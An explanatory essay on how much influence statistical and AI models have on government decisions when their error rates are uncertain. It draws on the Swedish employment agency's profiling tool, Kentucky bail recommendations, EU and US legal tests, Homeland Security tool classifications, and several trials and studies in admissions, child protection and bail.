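# How Much Influence an AI Model Should Have on Government Decisions When Its Errors Are Uncertain

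## The choice between giving a model more influence and giving it less

Government agencies use statistical and AI models to help decide who gets a benefit, a place on a job programme, bail or an inspection. Here, a model is any statistical or AI system whose output (a score, label, recommendation or draft) is used in a government decision. Its influence is how much its output changes final decisions, whatever its official role.

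An agency with a model has to choose how much influence to give it, usually before anyone knows how often the model is wrong. More influence captures more of the model's added value, meaning the improvement in outcomes, speed or cost over what officials would achieve without it. But if the model is worse than people believe, more influence spreads its mistakes further, and one fault can spoil thousands of decisions in the same way at once. Less influence limits that harm but leaves the errors of the present system in place.

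Neither giving a model more influence nor giving it less is better in every respect, so neither option can be ruled out without a trade-off. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) argues that such choices require balancing values such as accuracy, transparency and accountability, and that a pass/fail test can't settle them. He tests this view on a profiling tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service.

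### The Swedish profiling tool

The Swedish Public Employment Service, Arbetsförmedlingen, registers unemployed people and decides what help they get. In 2019 the government directed it to develop a statistical tool to make those decisions more consistent and accurate. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes how the agency was absorbing large budget cuts, closing local offices and handing job coaching to private firms, which left its caseworkers mainly to decide who qualifies for which help. Since 2020 the tool has helped them decide who should join Rusta och matcha ("Prepare and Match"), a programme in which a private provider coaches the jobseeker.

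The tool uses a prediction model to estimate a person's chance of finding work as a score, and a set of thresholds to turn that score into one of three recommendations. It recommends that people near the labour market search on their own with the agency's digital services. It recommends that people somewhat further away join Prepare and Match, where a finer grading sets how much the agency pays the provider. For people far from the labour market, it recommends a closer investigation or deeper support, such as vocational or language training.

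Caseworkers formally make the decision, but under the guidelines for the first version of the tool, which ran until April 2023, they were mainly supposed to follow its recommendation. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) reports from the agency's own documents that a caseworker needed approval from a special working group to put someone into Prepare and Match against the tool's recommendation.

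Ingrid, an invented jobseeker, is 56 and ran the payroll at a small-town furniture maker until it closed. On her first day out of work, in October 2022, she registers online. She enters her age, sex, country of birth, education, any disability, the job she wants, her experience in it and the hours she can work. The system adds her history with the agency and facts about her postcode, such as the unemployment rate and median income. It uses these 26 variables to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of two estimated probabilities, one for full-time and one for part-time work within six months, so it ranks people but isn't itself a true probability. In this example, Ingrid scores 0.45.

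A threshold is the score at which the recommendation changes. In the autumn of 2022, it was 0.2 for most people in their first 180 days of unemployment. The tool recommended intensive support below 0.2 and independent search above it. After day 180, the threshold rose with the length of unemployment, and the tool could also recommend Prepare and Match. Ingrid, who scores 0.45, gets independent search.

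The agency chose the number 0.2, and nothing about the labour market requires it. The agency considers its budget and how many people it wants in the programme when it sets its thresholds, and it sometimes changes them. Until September 2022, for example, the threshold started rising at day 250. A jobseeker's recommendation can therefore change even if her circumstances and the model stay the same.

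Within two weeks Ingrid has a remote meeting with a caseworker she did not choose and may never speak to again. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, so they cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one. They ask standard questions, including whether Ingrid expects to be working or studying within three months, but the model does not use her answer. (Denmark's employment service trained a model on such answers, and Berman and colleagues note that the jobseeker's own forecast was the strongest predictor.) If something in the file is wrong, the caseworker can correct it and run the tool again. If the file is right but they think Ingrid could use a coach because she last applied for a job in 1994, they have to go to the working group. The caseworker lets the recommendation stand, and Ingrid searches alone until the agency reviews her case six months later.

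In April 2023 Arbetsförmedlingen introduced a new model whose inputs include time already spent unemployed. According to Rambjer, caseworkers may now override it in any direction without approval. The agency's report to the government that autumn described the tool's result as one part of the material for the caseworker's overall assessment, which decides the matter whether the result is yes or no (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023).

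It is disputed whether practice follows that description. In November 2026 the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the tool, which the agency still uses. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (Kollega, 2026) reports that IMY is asking, among other things, whether using the tool is lawful and whether it amounts to automated decision-making, and that IMY set an inspection for 24 November. *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that IMY also planned to question caseworkers in the weeks after the inspection to find out whether any real human review takes place.

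### How a recommendation can be wrong

A false positive is a case the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it wrongly leaves unflagged. With the Swedish tool, a flag is a recommendation of support. If Ingrid searches alone for six months and finds nothing, the recommendation she received was a false negative. Suppose instead that she had scored 0.15 and gone into intensive support, when a former supplier would have hired her in week five. That would be a false positive, but it would be hard to detect because she would be in a classroom that week and the supplier would hire somebody else.

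Both errors do harm. Many unemployed people soon find work through their own contacts or by answering advertisements, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026), a short review of research on what helps the unemployed. Training takes up their time and can make their job search less effective, so it is poorly suited to people with good short-term prospects. A false positive may therefore delay a person's return to work, and it uses up public money. Ingrid cannot simply decline a place on a programme, since doing so can put her unemployment benefit at risk.

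However, the same review describes training as an investment that should begin as early as possible, and immediately for people who clearly have little chance without it. It also lists people over 55 among the groups at higher risk of getting stuck. If Ingrid is one of those who need retraining, she has lost half a year because of the false negative.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it to 0.5 would give Ingrid help from the first day, but it would also give help to everyone else between 0.2 and 0.5, including people who would have been back at work by Christmas without it.

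The agency has to give priority to the people at greatest risk of long unemployment, and it also has to raise overall employment, which means helping the people who benefit most from a programme. Rambjer shows that these aims coincide only under restrictive conditions. The tool forecasts whether Ingrid will struggle alone, but not whether a coach would help her. Following its recommendation may therefore be the wrong decision even when the forecast is correct, and the tool's accuracy figure measures only the forecast.

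An agency can plan for an error rate that it knows. If 30 in every 100 people whom the tool assigns to look for work on their own are still unemployed six months later, the agency can call everyone in after three months, move the threshold, or accept the error rate. Under error uncertainty, the agency does not know how often the model is wrong, or for whom. The true figure might be 15 or 50 instead of 30. Or it might be 30 overall but 60 among office workers over 55 in small towns, and the agency could not tell from the average that this group most needs its attention.

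The first Swedish model had a published accuracy of 68 per cent, but there was considerable uncertainty about that figure. Rambjer reports that when the agency checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained notes of a job or course of study missing from the registers. The model learned from those registers, which showed some people as still unemployed after they had found work. The agency's test also grouped together everyone who needed any kind of support. It therefore did not measure how well the tool separated people suited to Prepare and Match from people who needed deeper support, as Berman and colleagues point out, although that distinction helps determine who gets into the programme.

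### What an agency head would ask

The head of such an agency, when deciding whether caseworkers should follow the tool more closely or less, needs to compare it with the baseline, which is how the same decisions are or would be made without the model. For the Swedish tool, Berman and colleagues found no published comparison between the model in use and the caseworkers.

The closest comparison was an older test in which the agency asked caseworkers to predict how long jobseekers would take to find work, then compared their predictions with those of a much simpler statistical model. The simple model identified roughly 60 per cent of the people who went on to be unemployed for a long time, while the caseworkers identified about 10 per cent. The model also wrongly flagged around 15 per cent of the other jobseekers, compared with 3 per cent for the caseworkers. There was no clear difference for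 shorter spells of unemployment.

Apply those rates to 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 100 (an invented share) are heading for long unemployment:

| | Caseworkers alone | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of the 100 who need help | 10 | 60 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 90 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged, of the other 900 (false positives) | 27 | 135 |

Deciding without a model also produces errors, including 90 missed people. These errors attract less attention than a faulty algorithm does because many different officials make them one at a time and nobody keeps a tally. An agency head who rejects the model because of its 135 false alarms accepts the 90 misses, knowingly or not. Switching to the model would mean 50 fewer misses and 108 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm (108 divided by 50).

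That calculation assumes the error rates are known, so the head must also ask how often the model is wrong. Suppose the false-alarm rate was measured on old and patchy records and is really 25 per cent. The model then wrongly flags 225 people, 198 more than the caseworkers do, and a miss has to be nearly four times as bad as a false alarm to justify using the model. A head who thinks a miss is three times as bad would want the model at 15 per cent and refuse it at 25. If the head cannot tell from the evidence which of those rates is right, weighing the harms carefully will not settle the choice. The head also cannot safely assume that caseworkers will filter out the mistakes, since in Rambjer's data caseworkers' departures from the Swedish tool's recommendations were associated with slightly lower employment.

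The choice also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If someone can notice and challenge an error in time to avoid harm, an agency can accept more uncertainty about the model's error rate.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "A correctable error is one that somebody can notice, challenge and undo before it does lasting harm, and where errors are of that sort an agency can afford to be less sure of its error rate."]

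Ingrid can ask for a new meeting at any time, and the agency reruns the tool at each review. But she would have to suspect that the recommendation was wrong before she could challenge it. Letters sent under the tool's first version listed the four factors that had supposedly weighed most, always with length of unemployment first, but did not give the score or its distance from the threshold. Accounts differ on whether the agency even tells jobseekers about the profiling. Rambjer writes that it does, while Kollega relays press reports that it does not, and IMY is examining the question.

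Some errors also recur when the model is run again. If it misjudges office workers past 55 in small towns, it misjudges all of them, and will probably do so again in six months. Older people, foreign-born women and people with disabilities did worse in the first version of Prepare and Match than others Arbetsförmedlingen had assessed as having similar prospects. In 2023, the agency said one possible explanation was that the tool had misjudged some groups' job chances and so placed them at the wrong level. It also named the providers' methods, the payment rules and the programme's fit with participants' needs as possible causes, and did not determine which of them were responsible.

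## What it means for a model to influence a decision

An agency usually describes a model by its official role. A model informs when it gives staff a score or a fact to use as they like, and recommends when it names an action. It sets the default when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in, and decides when nobody can step in. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) describes a similar scale and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the step from prediction to recommendation.

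A model's influence depends on how staff use its output in practice, so the official role written in an agency's guidelines is a poor guide to it. Suppose a city has 12,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 1,200 visits a year. A model scores every restaurant for the risk of a hygiene breach, and the office's software lists the 1,500 with the highest scores. The scores are advisory, and inspectors drop 300 restaurants from the list because they know the kitchens. But nobody has time to look through the other 10,500 files. The score alone therefore rules out a visit to seven out of eight restaurants, without any inspector reviewing their files.

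### What an agency can adjust

An agency can raise or lower a model's influence without changing the model, for example by choosing what staff see. The Swedish caseworker sees a recommendation but no score. If the agency showed only the score, caseworkers would have to decide how to act on a score of 0.45, and they would not all decide the same way.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation also requires a policy choice. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for defendants who scored below 14 on a 24-point risk scale, which covered about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that, with the same risk scores, a cut-off of 4 would have been in line with the judges' existing practice.

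Some models now write text for staff. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system whose role is to "suggest" could produce a single risk score or several paragraphs. An official who receives a drafted refusal letter gets the reasons along with the answer, and has to write a new letter to reach a different answer.

The agency also chooses when staff see the output. An official who writes down a view before seeing the recommendation can compare the two, but has to read the whole file every time to form that view. Kentucky's judges could hear the risk level in the same short phone call as the facts of the case.

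A model also tends to be overridden less often when overriding it is harder. A Kentucky judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the line, while a Swedish caseworker in 2022 could need the working group's approval. Whether overrides improve decisions is a separate question.

Finally, the agency can change the share of cases that no person reads. The restaurant office could have its inspectors open a random sample of low-scoring files, or withhold the list in some districts. Requiring a signature on every decision would not be enough, because an official can sign 200 decisions in a batch without opening any of the files.

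### Why agreement rates mislead

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the model's output, is the easiest figure to collect. The inspectors in the restaurant office went against the list only in the 300 cases they dropped, so their agreement rate is 97.5 per cent, which looks like almost complete dependence on the model.

Most restaurants, however, would have gone without a visit anyway. Suppose that the inspectors would have visited 1,200 restaurants under their old rota, and that 400 of these are on the model's list and still get their visit. Inspectors who had never seen the list would then have agreed with it in 84 per cent of cases. The model changed 1,600 decisions, or 13 per cent of the total, with 800 restaurants gaining a visit and 800 losing one.

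A model's influence is the share of cases in which the decision made with the model differs from the one that would have been made without it. The agreement rate compares the decision made with the model to the model's output, so it doesn't account for what would have been decided without the model.

Nobody can observe what an agency would decide about the same restaurant in the same year both with and without the model, so the agency has to compare groups. It could randomly choose half its districts to receive the model's list, then compare where the two groups send their inspectors. It would have to compare which restaurants they visit as well as how many, because both groups make as many visits as they have staff for. Their visit rates would be identical even though the list had changed 13 per cent of decisions. A difference in visit rates is therefore only a lower bound on the share of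 decisions the model changed.

A cheaper method is to have staff record a decision, show them the model's output and count how many change their minds. But staff who know a recommendation is coming may not put much effort into their first decision.

Sometimes a change in the rules provides the comparison. In September 2022, the Swedish agency brought forward the rise in its threshold, so a person 200 days out of work could get a different recommendation in October than someone with the same score had got in August. If nothing else changed between those months, a difference in outcomes between the two groups would show the recommendation's effect.

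### The Kentucky bail recommendations

Albright found a comparison of this kind in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and recorded the judge's bail decision. From March 2011, the officers used one checklist to score the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but did not give the numerical score. On 8 June, a new state law recommended release without money bail (which Albright calls lenient bail) for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they serve as the comparison group.

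In a dataset of about 131,000 cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so the increase could partly reflect information that was new to them.

To separate the two, Albright compared defendants close to the cut-off. After the law, those scoring just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. Part of that gap came from judges hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and part from differences in criminal record, but both factors were already present before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of roughly 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 who got lenient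 bail.

Albright then estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law required it. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, the gap was 9.9 points after the law, only 2 points more than before. This implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If the label caused all of the earlier 6.5-point gap at the upper boundary, its full effect would be about 8 points, and extending it to the remaining fifth of cases would explain 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 points, an increase of just under 30 per cent. Her range for these marginal cases is 30 to 40 per cent.

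As a further check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without the label that they were low-risk, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

The law had changed about one decision in seven, but an agreement rate would have hidden this effect. Judges followed the lenient recommendation in roughly 46 per cent of the cases it covered (the original 31 per cent plus 15 points), so an observer might have concluded that they mostly ignored it.

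Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lowers the judge's personal cost of a mistake. In her model, a judge demands money bail when

r × b > j × c

Here r is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and b is the blowback the judge would then face. The chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail is j, and c is how bad jailing that person is for the judge. Let r be 0.2, b be 10, j be 0.5 and c be 3 (invented numbers). Then rb is 2 and jc is 1.5, so the judge demands money. Suppose the legislature then recommends release. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to the legislature if the defendant misses court or is rearrested. If that cuts the blowback from 10 to 7, rb falls to 1.4, which is less than jc, and the judge releases the same defendant on the same evidence.

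The same reasoning makes it riskier to be lenient when the recommendation is harsh. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after someone given low bail later committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

Her results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform people. They are weaker evidence that blame in particular explains the effect, since judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or save effort on a short call. She also cites a 2024 study by Hausman in which release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of removing the recommendations.

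### Four legal tests

Many laws distinguish decisions by whether an official has a role in them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

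Taken literally, "solely" excludes both versions of the Swedish tool, because a caseworker formally decides. The UK has since defined the word in its own version of the regulation, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*. By that definition, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A caseworker who cannot see the score and lets the recommendation stand might not count as meaningfully involved.

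The EU Court of Justice also moved away from the literal reading, in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The first Swedish tool probably meets this test, since the agency told caseworkers mainly to follow the recommendation. Whether the present tool meets it depends on how caseworkers behave, which the Swedish privacy authority planned to ask them about. A court could treat the Swedish case differently because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the Swedish agency both calculates the score and makes the decision.

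The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing influence directly. It places duties on "high-risk" systems in fields listed in its Annex III, which include judging eligibility for essential public assistance. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as the Swedish tool does when it predicts a person's job chances from personal data. If a coaching programme counts as essential public assistance, which is debatable, the tool is high-risk no matter how freely caseworkers override it.

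Those duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, a federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment or access to services. The agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give affected people access to human review and appeal. The memorandum does not define how much weight an output must have in a decision to count as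 a principal basis. An analysis in Just Security of the same phrase in earlier federal standards argued that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, not the main one.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, gives a more detailed reading for federal hiring. It describes the inquiry into whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision as "functional, not formal", meaning that the answer depends on what in fact supplied the justification. If an official examines the application, reaches an independent conclusion and records the grounds, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. If officials ratify outputs without reviewing the record behind them, the AI output is a principal basis, even if a person formally approves each result. A Swedish caseworker who let the tool's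 recommendation stand in 2022 without weighing the file would fall into the second group. A caseworker today could fall into either group, depending on what they do and write down.

Kupor's test differs from comparing decisions made with and without the model. Kentucky's judges heard the facts of each case and made their own decisions, so they might well count as independent reviewers. But the recommendation still changed many of their decisions.

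### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

The meaning of "principal basis" became a matter of public dispute in 2026, in a case involving the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Memorandum M-25-21 presumes that certain uses of AI, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but lets an agency determine that a particular use is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted the active uses in the inventory that DHS published in January. DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not. It determined that another 46 were not high-impact despite the presumption, in most cases on the grounds that the tool only supported decisions.

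ICE has used ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, since June 2025. The tool uses large language models to extract addresses from records such as warrants, and gives officers leads with the addresses attached. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) argues that the outputs are limited to address data in a standard format, that officers review and validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

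If ELITE does no more than that, the department has a reasonable case, since an address has no bearing on whether ICE may lawfully deport someone. But 404 Media's *ELITE* describes it as the app ICE uses to find neighbourhoods to raid, and addresses are central to deciding where to send officers. DHS's entry does not include the number of leads officers reject or a comparison with where they went before they had the tool, so it does not settle how much influence ELITE has.

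*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes a similar objection about automated surveillance towers on the border. DHS does not class the towers as high-impact, on the grounds that the AI only signals when something it has learned to recognise comes into view. Froude, a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border and so go where the alerts send them. The towers work much like the restaurant list. An agent can dismiss a false alert on arrival, but when the system overlooks a person, no alert prompts an agent to check.

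Froude's broader claim is less convincing. She argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it, so human review cannot justify keeping a tool off the high-impact list. Some influence is likely, but the memorandum requires more than that, and by her reasoning an ordinary search tool could qualify as high-impact. She also writes that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, but the January inventory gave that label to Mobile Fortify, the app ICE uses to identify people by their faces and fingerprints.

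DHS revised several classifications in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It moved an airport-security tool called Answer Engine up to high-impact and moved a visa database down, explaining that the database tool is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Customs and Border Protection also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted the risk-management details it had already filled in. Such a downgrade frees an agency from the memorandum's testing and monitoring duties, so the agency has less reason to collect evidence that could show the downgrade was wrong.

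## What a model adds to the decisions officials already make

In the restaurant example, the list moved 800 visits from one set of kitchens to another. That figure measures the model's influence, but the city would also want to know whether its inspectors find more dirty kitchens as a result. Suppose they find serious breaches in 200 of the 800 restaurants that gained a visit, and would have found them in 120 of the 800 that lost one. The model's added value is then 80 more serious breaches found each year. If both figures had been 150, the model would have changed just as many decisions without helping inspectors find more breaches.

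A full comparison covers officials alone, officials with the model, and the model alone. To let the model decide alone, the restaurant office could send inspectors to the 1,200 restaurants with the highest scores and forbid them to drop any. That would find more breaches if the inspectors have been dropping restaurants for poor reasons, and fewer if they know things about the kitchens that the score doesn't reflect.

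A model's accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model predicts better than officials or improves their decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens to decisions when a judge sees it. A score can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, if they ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

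### University admissions in Denmark

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, compared models with the baseline across Denmark, which handles applications to higher education through one central system. Each programme ranks its applicants by average school grade. It can also fill some places from a second ranking of applicants who ask to be included, which staff draw up from things like CVs, essays and admission tests. Between 25 and 30 per cent of students drop out.

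The researchers trained several models to predict which students would finish their degree. They trained the models on data from students who entered between 2006 and 2016, and tested them on about 47,000 who entered in 2017. The main versions used only school records and the programme each student entered.

The study compared the rankings by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen student who finished above a randomly chosen student who dropped out. A coin toss scores 50 per cent and a perfect ranking scores 100. The average grade, combined with an indicator for the programme, reached at most 64.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors, reached 68.5 per cent when it had the detailed grades. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reached 69.6 per cent.

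To measure the effect of those differences, Nielsen and colleagues simulated cutting about 10 per cent of places, as Danish universities have recently had to do. They simulated a cut rather than an expansion because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. The existing rankings would have turned away 4,025 students, 56.7 per cent of whom graduated. Logistic regression would have turned away a different 4,025, 47.3 per cent of whom graduated, so using it would have kept 377 more future graduates.

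They value each extra graduate at about $230,000 in additional tax, which gives the government roughly $86 million for each year's intake. They use the lowest of several published estimates of what a Danish degree adds to income. But they apply consumption tax to all of that extra income, including the part already paid in income tax. Applying it only to the income left after that would reduce the gain to about $74 million. They also assume that the cut does not make students switch programmes. If some of the capable students whom the grade ranking turns away would graduate from another course, the model's advantage shrinks further.

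Nielsen and colleagues stress that most of the improvement comes from using any model at all. The transformer beats logistic regression by only 1.1 points, but it would have kept 136 more graduates, which adds more than a third to the gain and is worth another $31 million a year. However, anyone can see how logistic regression weighs each grade. The researchers think an agency could make logistic regression comply with the EU's AI Act, but they are unsure whether the same is true of the transformer.

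### The assumed cost of overrides

The Danish study compares the existing rankings with a model that decides alone. No admissions officer worked with the model, yet the researchers' estimate of its running costs, $16.6 million a year, includes $15.6 million for graduates lost when people override it. A reader could easily take that as a finding that human oversight is expensive. The appendix shows where the number comes from:

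377 extra graduates × 18% × $230,000 = $15.6 million

The 18 per cent comes from another study, in which American judges overrode predictions in bail cases at that rate. Nielsen and colleagues assume that Danish officials would override the model equally often, and that every override would lose the model's whole advantage over the existing rankings. They describe the result as very uncertain.

There is little reason to expect the American rate to hold in Denmark because, unlike a judge releasing a defendant, an admissions officer who admits one applicant has to reject another. The second assumption, that an official who has seen both the score and the file does no better than a ranking by grades, matters more. If overrides lost only half of the model's advantage, the cost would fall to $7.8 million. If officials mostly overrode the model when they knew something the grades did not show,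 such as an illness during the exams, overrides would produce more graduates and the cost would become a gain. Officials could also do worse than the old rankings, in which case $15.6 million is too low.

The formula still allows a rough test. At an override rate of 18 per cent, each override would have to do more than five times the assumed damage to eliminate the estimated $86 million benefit. The model could therefore still be beneficial even if many overrides were harmful, but the study contains no evidence on whether they would be.

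### A child protection trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happens when officials work with a model. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of child abuse and neglect. They have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and they send one in about 30 per cent of cases.

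The model gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It is a form of logistic regression, trained on about 500,000 past records, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child protection. Its AUC is 76 per cent. It does not use the new allegation, and the workers could already look up nearly all of its inputs.

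For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned households with a total of 4,681 children to two groups. The teams could see the score for families in only one group. They did not have to consult it, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

Child protection records partly reflect the agency's own choices, so Grimon and Mills measured harm from statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable trips to the emergency room, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see than among those whose scores they could not. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20. Injury admissions were 21 per cent lower, at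 about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, but the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was slightly higher (p = 0.068).

This is reasonable evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. All six outcomes moved in the right direction, and the researchers had registered them in advance. However, they had not registered the way of combining them, and a simple count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10).

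The teams investigated no more families than before and did not shift their visits towards children with high scores, but they chose different families. The children they decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards than the unvisited children in the other group. Among the children they did visit, investigators found existing injuries in about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without the score. The teams also investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, whom they had been visiting at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. However, the trial included only 170 Black children.

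With the score available, the teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words that separate old events from new ones, such as "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the reduction in harm came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped because it saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what the new allegation meant given that history. The changes in wording are small, and the researchers accept that any reminder to think about family history might have worked as well.

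The researchers could not let the model decide alone, because state law requires a visit for some allegations whatever the score. Instead they calculated the best results it could have achieved by sending investigators to the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. When the workers had visited a child whom the model would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. When the model would have visited a child whom the workers had passed over, they assumed that the visit would have helped, and tried a range of values for the benefit. Even with these assumptions, which favoured the model, it did slightly worse alone than the workers did with its scores for any realistic benefit, though the gap was too small to rule out chance. It would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the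 workers did on their own.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it led to about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm, saving the public $1.25 million at $62,500 per child. They had not registered that result in advance, so the saving is less certain than the cost.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court found no improvement in the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people using their age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of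 signature release or cash bail.

An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives full counts for the 1,891 first arrests in the interim data. The judge's decision matched the model's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9 per cent when the judge could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened even if the judge had not seen the recommendation. The share of people who had to post cash bail was almost the same, at 25.6 and 25.2 per cent respectively, so the recommendation mainly changed who had to post it.

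Those changes did not make the decisions more accurate. The researchers counted two errors: demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released, and releasing someone who was arrested again. Nobody can observe the first error directly. But because cases were chosen at random to come with a score, the groups with and without scores should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released. If the judge releases two more of these people per 100 cases in one group, that group must have two fewer needless demands for cash bail per 100 cases. By this measure, neither type of error changed by a statistically significant amount, and the overall error rate stayed the same.

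The trial's interim data cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use them to illustrate their method ahead of the final analysis. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier paper on the trial evaluated only one judge, and other judges might make better or worse use of the same score.

The researchers also estimated how the formula's recommendations would have done alone. Because nobody in the trial was bailed on a recommendation alone, they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, following the formula would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions, with no clear difference in releases that led to a new arrest. The judge was the better choice for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show that either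 was better.

Other models have done better against other judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a more complex model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find modest effects at most across the trials and observational studies of judges who actually received a score.

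Neither trial shows why social workers gained from a score and the judge did not. The score may have helped the Colorado teams because they had only a few minutes to digest a scattered family history, and it summarized that history for them. The Wisconsin judge received recommendations that tended to be harsher than the judge's own view, on a question the judge already answered better than the formula did.

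### Simple scores and language models

Both trials tested simple statistical scores, and the Danish figure of $86 million also comes from such a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools now used in criminal justice are of this kind. The trials and the Danish figure are therefore weak evidence about language models, which can read the documents in a case file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one language model, Meta's Llama 3. They gave it the facts used in the Public Safety Assessment and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the formula, it chose needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, and it was given only a short list of facts about age and criminal record, not a case file.

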